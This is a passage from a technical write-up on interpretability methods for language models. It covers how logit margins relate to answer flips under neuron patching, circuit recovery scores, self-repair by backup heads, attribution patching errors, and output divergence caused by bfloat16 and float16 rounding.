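| Questions flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where the generated text began with the intermediate answer | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
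| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Typical relative margin drop | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Typical drop with values from a different two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, by question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

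No question needed all twelve neurons, and for eight questions a single neuron was enough. The Lion King question needed more than most, with four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. The effect grew gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, although the subsets' effects were typically about a fifth smaller than the sum.

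The row for values from a different two-step question is the content-matched control. Those values contain nothing about Simba, yet patching them in typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin (with wide uncertainty, from 2% to 140% for Qwen3-1.7B). Much of the effect therefore seems to be general disruption of the answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer. However, the neurons do seem specific to their own question. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on the other questions, using values from each question's own first step, the margin typically dropped by only 9% to 18%.

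Whether a group of neurons looked unique depended heavily on the clean margin. Across the three models, the whole group flipped the answer to 28 questions. For 13 of the 15 questions with a clean margin below 4, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. The same was true for only 4 of the 13 questions with a margin of 4 or more. The four questions that the whole group failed to flip all had margins of at least 4.6.

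This is partly arithmetic, because each of two separate subsets has to remove the whole margin, m, without help from the other. If each neuron's effect lowered the margin and the effects added up, the whole group would have to lower it by more than 2m. A group that can lower the margin by 6 logits could then contain two such subsets when m is 2, but not when m is 4. A claim that a behaviour depends on one particular set of neurons, or that it has many redundant sets, is therefore partly a claim about how close the answer was to changing before the intervention.

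The pattern is tentative. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B, and many of the 28 cases are the same question in different models, so they aren't independent. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the logit difference alone, without checking that the model would write the intermediate answer. Yavuz recommends that reports of this kind include the clean margin, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and a content-matched control.

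### When the margin and accuracy disagree

Shreyas and colleagues edited the weights of medical language models, rather than their activations, and measured both margins and accuracy. Each MLP neuron has a column of weights that determines what it adds to the residual stream. The edit replaces the magnitude of every weight in the column with the column's average magnitude and keeps the signs. A column of (3, −1, 0.5, −1.5) becomes (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5), so the magnitudes still add up to 6. The edit is meant to leave the neuron in place while removing the differences in magnitude between its weights.

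The edit reduces the Euclidean length of this column from about 3.54 to 3.00, and it shortens any column whose weights differ in magnitude. Some of the effect could therefore come from weakening the neuron rather than from removing the pattern. Shreyas and colleagues found rank correlations of at most 0.24 between how varied a column's weights were and how large its effect was, so shortening is unlikely to explain which columns had the largest effects.

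Their score, Empirical Margin Sensitivity, is the average fall in the fixed-competitor margin when they edit one column. Using MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they selected columns whose effect was more than two standard deviations above that of random columns. They found 38 to 66 such columns in each of six medical models, and estimate that at most 18% to 27% of these are false discoveries. They then measured the same columns on two other sets of medical questions, MedMCQA and PubMedQA.

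Editing a single column had very little effect. In MedGemma, the average clean margin on MedQA was about 18 logits. Editing a selected column lowered it by 0.034 logits on average, compared with 0.001 for a random column. The researchers also edited the top 32 columns of each model together.

| Model | Margin drop in logits | Drop as a share of the clean margin | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
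|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.69 | 9.2% | −5.7 |
| BioMed-L3 | 1.36 | 11.3% | −7.0 |
| AlphaMed-8B | 3.20 | 11.6% | −8.7 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 2.70 | 12.8% | −8.0 |
| Meditron | 0.64 | 13.1% | −6.7 |
| AFM-OpenMed | 0.53 | 9.9% | −6.0 |

Measured in logits, the drops differ by a factor of six between models, but they are all between 9% and 13% of the clean margin, and the accuracy losses are also similar. Losing a tenth of the average margin can change this many answers because some questions start with margins much smaller than average.

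When only one column was edited, margin and accuracy no longer moved together. Editing the top column of AlphaMed-7B lowered the margin by 0.595 logits, but accuracy rose by 0.33 percentage points, or one question out of 300. In Meditron, the margin fell by 0.06 logits and accuracy rose by 1.33 points, or four questions. Accuracy on 300 questions is too coarse to measure the effect of one neuron, and it reflects only the net change, because answers that became right offset answers that became wrong.

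In two of the models, MedGemma and BioMed-L3, the margin and accuracy results seem to conflict. The edits raised the average PubMedQA margin by 0.018 and 0.026 logits per column, respectively. If these columns were holding the margin down, removing them might improve accuracy. But when Shreyas and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with their averages, PubMedQA accuracy fell by 0.4 points in MedGemma and 3.3 in BioMed-L3. They suggest two explanations: averaging activations is a different intervention from editing weights, and the selected group also contains columns that support the PubMedQA margin.

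Another, simpler explanation is that the margins were measured only on questions the model already answered correctly. A larger margin on those questions can't raise accuracy, so the two results are compatible. Neither shows whether editing these columns would correct a wrong answer.

AlphaMed-8B shows the opposite gap. Averaging its selected neurons reduced MedQA accuracy from 71.3% to 42.9%, the largest fall in the study. Accuracy didn't change on MedMCQA and rose 0.8 points on PubMedQA, even though the weight edits had lowered the margins on both. The neurons apparently support answers on all three sets, but on the last two, either the margins were large enough to keep the answers from changing, or averaging affected the answers less than the weight edits did. These ablation runs had no random comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of the fall on MedQA averaging any 64 neurons would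 have caused.

### Judging a circuit by the margin it recovers

Researchers often test a candidate circuit by disrupting the rest of the model and measuring how much of the logit difference remains. The usual score is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, divided by the average for the whole model. *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery*, a guide to this metric, counts a score between 95% and 105% as a full explanation of the margin. Because the score compares averages, it can fall in that range even when the circuit gets individual decisions wrong.

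| | Clean margin | Margin with the circuit alone | Recovery | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | +4 | +6 | 150% | Yes |
| Second prompt | +1 | −1 | −100% | No |
| Average | +2.5 | +2.5 | 100% | One of two |

The circuit is off by 2 logits on both prompts, but the errors cancel in the average. Averaging the two recovery percentages instead gives 25%, so the result depends on what we average. The average size of the error (2 logits here) and the share of decisions preserved would each reveal these errors.

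Heimersheim and Nanda point out a related difficulty with parts that work against the answer. Suppose a model's helpful parts add 8 logits to the margin and its harmful parts subtract 4, for a total of 4. A circuit with half the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones also gives 4, so it scores 100%. Some researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. It penalises deviations in either direction, but it also penalises deviations unrelated to the task.

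The score also depends on its zero point. *A Implies B* (2024) looked for the circuit that Gemma-2-9B uses to solve small logic problems. One problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states which of A, B and D are true, and asks about C. Changing the question to E changes which fact the model should cite first. The researchers kept 13 attention heads at their normal values and fixed all the others at the values they took on the altered question. The average logit difference between the two answers was then 94% of normal. They also removed from the circuit each of four families of heads, which they named for their apparent roles.

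When no heads have their normal values, the ratio is −1.0 rather than 0, because the altered question's answer then has the higher logit by an equally large margin. The last column converts each ratio to Zhang and Nanda's scale, on which the altered run is 0% and the clean run is 100%.

| Heads kept at their normal values | Ratio to the normal logit difference | Share of the way from altered to clean |
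|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 | 97% |
| All but those that locate the rule | −0.97 | 1.5% |
| All but those that move the rule's information | −0.40 | 30% |
| All but those that process the facts | 0.17 | 58.5% |
| All but those that decide | −1.11 | −5.5% |
| None | −1.0 | 0% |

*A Implies B* concludes that every family of heads is critical because removing any one leaves the circuit with almost no effect. That is convincing for the rule-locating heads and the decision heads. But without the fact-processing heads, the remaining circuit still covers more than half of the distance between the two answers. Its logit difference of 0.17 seems negligible only when measured from zero, where the two answers are tied.

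### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can understate a part's contribution because later parts of the model sometimes make up for its loss. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example from the Mary and John task, when a researcher ablates one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output, a backup head that normally contributes little begins to do the same job. They also cite research that calls this self-repair the Hydra effect and found that backups restored about 70% of what the model had lost.

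Suppose a head supplies 2.0 of the 2.5 logits by which "Paris" leads "London". Without compensation, ablating it would reduce the margin to 0.5, a drop of 80%. If a backup head restores 70% of the loss, or 1.4, the margin falls only to 1.9, a drop of 24%. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing, because it contributed nothing to the margin in the clean run. The margin falls by the full 2.0 only when both are ablated. Testing every combination is hard, though, because even GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs.

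Patching in the other direction can help. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a head and its backup to an OR gate, in which either input is enough. Disrupting one input has no effect while the other still works, but restoring either one in an otherwise disrupted run brings back the output. If two parts are both necessary, as in an AND gate, disrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one has no effect. Running both kinds of experiment therefore finds parts that one kind alone would miss.

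Researchers can also measure the compensation itself with path patching, which changes what one chosen part of the model receives from another and leaves everything else as it was. If they remove the head's contribution only from the final output, the later layers still receive its original signal, so they don't compensate. In the example, the margin then falls by the full 2.0. An ordinary ablation lowers it by 0.6, so the compensation is 1.4. Some of this may come from the final normalisation instead of a backup head, which researchers can check by holding the normalisation scale at its clean value, as with entropy neurons.

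Later tests can also miss neurons that compensate for each other if the neurons are selected one at a time. Yavuz measured every subset of a group of twelve neurons, which would have revealed any such pair within the group, and found few pairs whose joint effect differed clearly from the sum of their separate effects (22 of 2,112 across the three models). But each neuron was chosen because it had a large measured or estimated effect alone, so a neuron that acts only when another fails would probably not have been included.

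## Attributing a margin to parts of the model or the input

Ablating components one at a time takes a separate run for each, while attribution methods need only one or a few runs to score them all. But a high attribution score doesn't guarantee that removing the component would change the answer, so attributions are most useful for deciding what to test.

### Direct attribution

Write r_i for what component i adds to the residual stream x at the last position, counting the token's original vector and any bias vectors inside the layers as components too. With RMSNorm, the gap between the chosen token c and its strongest competitor k is

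$$z_c - z_k = \frac{(\tilde w_c - \tilde w_k)\cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + (b_c - b_k) .$$

Replacing x with the sum of the r_i, and holding σ(x) at its clean value, gives

$$z_c - z_k = \sum_i A_i + (b_c - b_k), \qquad A_i = \frac{(\tilde w_c - \tilde w_k)\cdot r_i}{\sigma(x)} .$$

A_i is the component's direct contribution to the gap. It is positive if the component's output raises the logit of c more than the logit of k. The contributions and the difference in token biases add up exactly to the margin. If the model uses LayerNorm, the sum also includes a fixed term, (w_c − w_k) · β, where β is LayerNorm's learned offset. If the model caps its logits, the formula applies to the gap before the cap.

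The sum is exact only if it includes every term. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) begins a longer attribution method with the same projection, but drops the layers' bias vectors because they don't depend on the input. That is reasonable for ranking components, but the remaining contributions may no longer add up to the gap.

Suppose three components produce all the logits in the Paris example. The last two columns compare each component's effect on "Paris" with its effect on "London" and with its average effect on the four tokens.

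| Component | Paris | London | Rome | the | Paris minus London | Paris minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early MLP | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention head | +6.0 | +2.5 | +4.0 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| Late MLP | +3.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Total | 12.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | +2.5 | +2.9 |

The early MLP adds 3.0 to the logit of "Paris", a quarter of the total, but it adds the same amount to every other logit, so it doesn't change the margin. The late MLP also adds 3.0 to "Paris", but it adds 4.0 to "London", so it reduces the margin by 1.0.

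Direct attribution counts only what a component writes straight to the output. An early attention head might find the word "France" and pass it to later layers that produce "Paris". The head's direct contribution could be close to zero even though the answer depends on the head.

### Why a raw logit is a poor target

Attributing the raw logit of "Paris" would give the early MLP and the late MLP equal credit. In a real model, the shared part of the logits can be far larger than the differences between them, and the attribution then mostly explains the shared part.

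Chen and colleagues found this problem in GPT-2 Small when they tested AttnLRP, an existing method that passes a number from the output back through the layers and gives each input token a share. The shares add up to the starting number. GPT-2's raw logit for the predicted token is around −100, so the method distributed a large negative number that carried almost no information about the prediction. The shares had a negative sum on 99.5% of examples.

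Chen and colleagues checked the resulting rankings by zeroing the input tokens' vectors cumulatively, from the highest share to the lowest and then in the opposite order. If a ranking is good, the probability of the predicted token should fall sooner when the tokens with the highest shares are zeroed first. A random ranking passes this test on about half of sentences. AttnLRP passed on 6% when it started from the raw logit, so its ranking was close to backwards. It passed on 99% when it started from the centred logit, which is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

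Centring the logits and subtracting one competitor's logit both remove any constant that every logit shares. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that TransformerLens, a widely used software library for interpretability, centres logits by default. However, centring compares a token with the average token, so attributing a margin requires subtracting the competitor's logit. In the table, the late MLP has a centred contribution of +0.9 because it raises "Paris" more than the average token, but it reduces the margin between "Paris" and "London" because it raises "London" even more.

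### Contrastive attribution to input words

Researchers have used the same subtraction to explain a prediction by the words of the prompt. The 2022 paper *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* adapted three existing methods for this. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, describe how each works:

- Input erasure deletes one word and measures how much the target's score falls relative to the foil's.
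- Gradient norm takes the derivative of the difference between the two scores with respect to a word's vector, and uses the size of that derivative. The result has no sign, so it can't distinguish a word that favours the target from one that favours the foil.
- Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the word's vector, which does give a sign.

Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI-Logit, builds on direct attribution. An attention layer's output is a weighted sum over the positions in the text, so its contribution to a logit splits into one part per position. But in a middle layer, the vector at each position is already a mixture of several input words, so ALTI-Logit estimates the proportions of the mixture and divides the position's contribution among the words in those proportions. In their example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word, "time". The word "upon"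 makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. The contrastive version computes each input word's contribution to the target's logit and to the foil's, then subtracts the second from the first.

When GPT-2 Small had to choose between "has" and "have" in one sentence, ALTI-Logit attributed the choice to "report", the noun that determines the verb's form. The three older methods did not, and they disagreed with one another. On sets of grammatical tests, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version that ignores mixing identified the deciding word more consistently than the older methods. ALTI-Logit had the advantage when that word was far from the verb.

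These tests assume that the model relies on the word that grammatically determines the correct answer. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences because words such as "many" also showed whether the subject was plural, so the model could have relied on those instead. The word scores don't add up to the whole gap because they leave out the MLPs' contributions to the output, which the method keeps as separate terms.

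ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights from the clean run as fixed, although changing a word would usually change them. How much this matters depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that 90% of the effect of patching a whole internal state remained when the attention weights were frozen, but that much of the unintended effect of patching along a learned direction came through those weights.

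### Estimating an intervention's effect from a gradient

A gradient can include a component's indirect effects through later layers. Let a be the component's activation in the clean run and a + δ the value that an intervention would give it. Write F for the fixed-competitor margin as a function of this activation. If F changed at a constant rate, the effect of the intervention would be

$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a F \cdot \delta .$$

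Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, the gradient is (0.8, 0.6) and the intervention changes the activation by (−0.5, −1.0). The estimated effect is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −1.0, so a clean margin of 2.5 should fall to 1.5.

The method is called attribution patching. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. To estimate the effect of replacing a component's output with zeros, a researcher sets δ = −a. For the last MLP, with the normalisation scale held fixed, the estimate is then exactly −A_i, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

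### Where the estimate fails

**Curvature.** Gradients measure the slope at the clean run, and the slope may change on the way to the patched value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. They found that most of this curvature comes from the later layers. A correction based only on the curvature of a neuron's own activation function had errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

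Attention shows how large the error can be. Suppose a head gives a position an attention weight of 0.001. The weight's slope is also about 0.001 per unit of attention score, so a gradient predicts that raising the score by 6.9 would add only 0.007 to the weight. The weight would actually rise to about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Patching*, describe the general problem: where the metric is locally flat, the gradient underestimates components that matter. Averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and patched values helps, but needs more backward passes. Another option is a single gradient taken halfway, which is exact if the margin follows a quadratic curve. Such midpoint gradients came close to the true effects at the final readout in *Whose Effect Is It?*

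Removing a component can change which token is the strongest competitor. In the three-component example, the late MLP contributes −1.0 to the gap between "Paris" and "London", and removing it with everything else unchanged widens that gap from 2.5 to 3.5. But the logits are then 9.0 for "Paris", 7.0 for "Rome", 6.5 for "the" and 5.5 for "London". "Rome" is now the strongest competitor, so the margin falls from 2.5 to 2.0. The attribution is correct for the gap to "London" but has the wrong sign for the margin.

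**A changed normalisation scale.** Direct attribution holds σ(x) fixed, but an actual intervention changes it. With RMSNorm and no token biases, multiplying the full gradient by a component's output gives

$$A_i - m\,s_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{r_i\cdot x}{\|x\|^2} ,$$

where s_i is the component's share of the squared length of x. The shares add up to 1 and the A_i add up to m, so these scores always add up to zero. This makes sense because scaling up every component equally leaves the logits unchanged, but it means that they can't serve as a division of the margin.

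Suppose a component has A_i = 0.2 and s_i = 0.4, its output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, and the margin is 2.5. With the scale held fixed, the predicted margin after removing the component is 2.3. The full gradient predicts 3.3. The actual margin is about 3.0, because removing the component also shrinks σ(x) to √0.6 (about 77%) of its former value, and 2.3/0.77 is about 3.0.

**Interactions between components.** If an intervention changes components i and j together, the second-order error includes the cross term δ_i · H_ij δ_j. Both estimation and exact patching miss this term when they treat one component at a time, so checking each estimate separately does not fix the problem. Backup heads are one example. The cross terms may be small, as in Yavuz's groups of twelve neurons, whose separate effects nearly added up to their joint effect.

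### How well estimates match real patching

Zhang and Wang compared the two on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error of the estimates by the range of true effects.

| Task | Combinations tested | Error of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names, as in the Mary and John task | 5 | 15–22% |
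| Completing a range of years with a later year | 4 | 7–44% |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% |

The tasks may not be the only reason for these differences. Zhang and Wang created the altered prompts by swapping names in the name task but inserting a random token in the other two. They also measured the log-probability of the correct token rather than a margin. Log-probability levels off as the probability approaches 1, which may add curvature that a logit difference would not have.

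The estimates ranked components moderately well, with a Kendall's τ between 0.35 and 0.72 (this rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones). But individual errors could be large. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one GPT-2 attention head in the name task by a factor of 4.4, so it ranked the head 27th when its effect was the seventh largest.

Adding the second-order term, which takes one more backward pass, reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the error fell from 20% to 8% on the name task, but only from 53% to 51% on factual recall. In the remaining case, the name task in Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

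The same term can help identify inaccurate estimates. Zhang and Wang divide the term's size by the size of the original estimate and flag components for which the result is above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) used a logit difference as their metric, so their results apply more directly to margins. In an illustration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. In Gemma-2-9B, they patched MLP neurons exactly, starting with those with the largest estimates, until the total remaining error fell to 1% of the total effect. This took 32 neurons per layer for matching verbs to subjects, 2,416 for the name task and 5,664 for factual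 recall.

They found that errors on one prompt often have the same sign, so the estimates can be corrected with less computation. A researcher can patch a small representative sample of neurons, take the median error, and add it to all the unchecked estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than spending the same computing time checking the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because using the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine tests.

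Agreement between the two methods in one model is little evidence that they will agree in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them in models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 in one model and 0.09 in the other. The paper did not measure margins between tokens, but a researcher could not have told from the method alone which model's estimates were accurate.

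### From a large contribution to a flip

Whether removing a component flips the answer depends on both the component's effect and the clean margin. The attention head in the example contributes 3.5 logits. If removing it changes nothing else, the margin falls from 2.5 to −1.0 and "London" becomes the top token. On another prompt with a margin of 6.0, the same head could again be the largest contributor, at 3.5 logits, but removing it would leave "Paris" ahead by 2.5.

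A researcher can therefore use the estimated relative margin drop to decide which interventions to run. The cutoff should be well below 1 because of the errors above. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and an estimated drop of 0.6 is too small by a factor of 4.4, the real drop would be about 2.6 and the answer would flip. The estimate can also be too large, particularly if later layers compensate for the missing component. The only way to know whether the answer changes is to run the intervention and check the new top token.

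A component can also make a large contribution that depends little on the prompt. Chen and colleagues traced contributions back through GPT-2 Small on the name task, and then did the same on control prompts in which no name appeared twice. In layers 2 to 6, the heads that earlier research had linked to the task appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Components in the first layer scored high on both sets, much as a constant bias would. Removing such a component might still flip the answer, but that wouldn't show that the component carries information about the particular prompt, as with the nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's capital-city questions.

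### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers also use flips to evaluate attributions. A deletion test removes input tokens from highest to lowest attribution score and records how soon the prediction changes. An insertion test starts with the tokens removed, restores them in the same order, and records how soon the original prediction returns.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran both tests on two sets of film reviews and a set of yes-or-no questions. They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and plotted the share of predictions that differed from the original. A good attribution should produce a large area under the deletion curve and a small area under the insertion curve.

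The deletion and insertion tests can give conflicting results. For Llama-3.1-8B on the longer film reviews, a method called integrated gradients had a deletion area of 0.169, slightly worse than the 0.177 for random scores. Its insertion area was 0.128, clearly better than the 0.172 for random scores. Its top-ranked words were apparently enough to restore many predictions, but removing them did not change the predictions any sooner than removing random words.

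A text with many missing words is also unlike the model's training data, so a flip may be a reaction to damaged text. One alternative keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and zeroes the vectors of the rest. Huang and Chan found that this favours methods that give high scores to everything. Random scores kept about 80 words per review, while most real methods kept about 20 or fewer. Random scores also came second of eight on a measure of how well the kept words preserved the output. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Removing a fixed 5% at each step avoids this particular problem.

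Counting flips has another weakness. As Huang and Chan note, a flip shows only that the prediction has crossed a boundary, and how soon that happens depends on the clean margin. Suppose five words in a 20-word text each add 1.0 to the margin and the other 15 add nothing. A good attribution ranks those five first, while a poor one ranks one of them first and the other four last.

| Clean margin | Deletions before a flip, good ranking | Deletions before a flip, poor ranking |
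|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6.0 | No flip | No flip |

The test separates the two rankings only at the middle margin, so a good attribution method may score hardly better than a poor one if most examples have very small or very large margins. The areas also can't be compared directly between two models, because the model with larger margins will usually flip later under any ranking. It helps to compare each area with the area for random scores on the same examples, because the margins are then the same. Researchers can also group the examples by clean margin or record the relative margin drop after each deletion. The relative drop would distinguish the two rankings in all three rows.

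## Predicting flips from rounding and quantization

Running the same weights on another GPU, in a larger batch or in another number format changes the logits slightly and can unintentionally flip the model's output. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory, usually changes the logits more. None of these changes targets a particular component, so attribution is little help in predicting a flip. It is more useful to compare the margin with the noise scale, which is the typical size of the change in the margin.

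### Why the same model gives different logits

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 still leaves 1.0.

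Each logit is typically a sum of thousands of products, and the layers before it compute many more such sums. GPUs split each sum into parts and add them up in parallel. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* explains that the software chooses how to split a sum based on the GPU and the shape of the matrices. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication, also round differently from one generation to the next. The software stacks the vectors of all the prompts in a batch into one matrix, so a prompt's logits can depend on how many other prompts the GPU is processing at the same time.

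These differences are usually repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found no flips when it ran each text alone twice, but some when it ran the same texts in batches. The effect also depended on text length. In one small Qwen model, moving from a batch of 1 to a batch of 8 changed the margin at about half of all positions when the texts were 384 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long. Testing only the longer texts would therefore have missed the effect of batch size.

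Small rounding differences can greatly change a long text, because every token after a flip follows a different context. Yuan and colleagues ran several models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. The standard deviation of answer length for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero with 32-bit numbers.

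### Ties in bfloat16

Bfloat16 has seven mantissa bits, which place a number between one power of two and the next. It therefore has 2⁷ = 128 values from 16 up to 32, evenly spaced 16/128 = 0.125 apart. Formats with more mantissa bits have finer spacing.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Spacing between 8 and 16 | Spacing between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 |
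| float32 | 23 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000019 |

Suppose a model computes logits of 20.03 and 19.98 for its two leading tokens. Bfloat16 stores both as 20.0, so they tie, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which token greedy decoding picks. Rounding can also widen a gap. Logits of 20.07 and 20.05 lie on either side of a rounding boundary, so bfloat16 stores them as 20.125 and 20.0, increasing the margin from 0.02 to 0.125.

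In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two bfloat16 runs diverged at a position where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The margin, calculated as the logarithm of the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller, was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. A change of one bfloat16 step may therefore have been enough to cause the flip.

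### One model in two 16-bit formats

Du and colleagues compared greedy decoding in bfloat16 and float16 on the same GPU. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. For TinyLlama-1.1B, their main test model, the texts differed on 59 of 100 school maths problems.

They then compared these 59 prompts with the other 41. The two groups had very different margins, but their rounding errors were similar in size. At the last layer, the distance between the two runs' internal vectors was 1.02 for the diverging prompts and 1.14 for the agreeing ones. The part of the error that affected the gap between the top two tokens was also nearly the same, at 0.025 for the diverging prompts and 0.026 for the agreeing ones.

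Du and colleagues report these margins in several analyses, and the values don't match.

| Analysis | Diverging prompts | Agreeing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of all the margins, median | about 0.00001 | about 5.9 |
| Layer-by-layer comparison | 0.039 | 5.733 |
| Comparison at the first differing token, median | 0.0 | 2.69 |
| Comparison at the first differing token, mean | 0.015 | 3.93 |

They explain that the layer-by-layer comparison and the later one measured margins at different sets of positions. They identify the values in the second row as medians only in an appendix. The 0.00001 in the first row probably stands in for zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show. The median is exactly zero because 30 of the 59 diverging prompts had exact ties. In every version, the margins differed by a factor of at least a hundred, but a precise ratio such as "150 times" depends on the analysis.

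As expected from the exact flip condition, the margins were small where the flips occurred, because a disturbance that typically changes a gap by about 0.04 can rarely overcome a large margin. More informatively, the error was about the same size in both groups, so knowing how much rounding error a prompt had accumulated would not have helped to predict whether its text would diverge.

Du and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts a flip when the change in the gap between the top two tokens exceeds the smaller of the two runs' margins. The rule was right at 88% of the tested positions in TinyLlama and 89% in Qwen2.5-3B. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right at 63% and 55%. The rule can't predict flips in advance because measuring the change in the gap requires running both formats.

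Flips often cancel out in the overall accuracy. Switching formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B was right on 19 of 100 maths problems, but its accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other. On programming problems, 73.8% of its programs differed in their text between formats, but 97.6% had the same test result.

### Recomputing the closest choices

If flips occur where the margin is small, a model could use more precise arithmetic only at those positions. Du and colleagues recomputed the final multiplication by the unembedding matrix in 32-bit numbers whenever the margin fell below 0.001. The recomputation occurred at about 1% of positions and slowed generation by less than 4%. The table shows how often the two formats then produced identical text on the maths problems.

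| Model | Identical before | Identical after |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 41% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 59% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.001 is far smaller than the gap between neighboring 16-bit values at ordinary logit sizes, so it probably catches only exact ties. This would explain why thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked about equally well. It also fits the TinyLlama results. The threshold triggered recomputation on 30 of the 59 diverging prompts, the same as the number of exact ties, and recomputation repaired 22 of those 30. On the other 29 prompts, the margin was above the threshold when the texts diverged.

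Recomputing just the two leading logits worked as well as recomputing the whole vocabulary, but more extensive recomputation did worse. Recomputing at every position took about 2.5 times as long and gave identical text on 60% of prompts instead of 63%. Including the final normalisation in the recomputation lowered the share of identical texts to 44%. Du and colleagues attribute the worse results to recomputing safe positions, which can produce text that matches neither of the original two versions. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, as a change of temperature does, had no effect.

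The gain also depends on the hardware and batch size. For Qwen2.5-3B it was 3 percentage points on one type of GPU and 20 on another. For TinyLlama it disappeared at a batch size of 8. No change to the arithmetic can remove all of the disagreement, because rounding the original weights to bfloat16 and to float16 gives two slightly different models. Even when Du and colleagues did all the computation in 32-bit numbers, TinyLlama's two versions produced identical text on only 88% of the maths problems.

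They estimate that about 98% of the change in each logit arises in the final multiplication, but one of their experiments suggests that the earlier layers matter more than this estimate implies. They took the final normalised vector from the float16 run and inserted it into the bfloat16 run, keeping the multiplication in bfloat16. In 71% of 34 cases, the output switched to the float16 run's token. If nearly all of the change came from the multiplication, replacing its input should rarely have changed the token.

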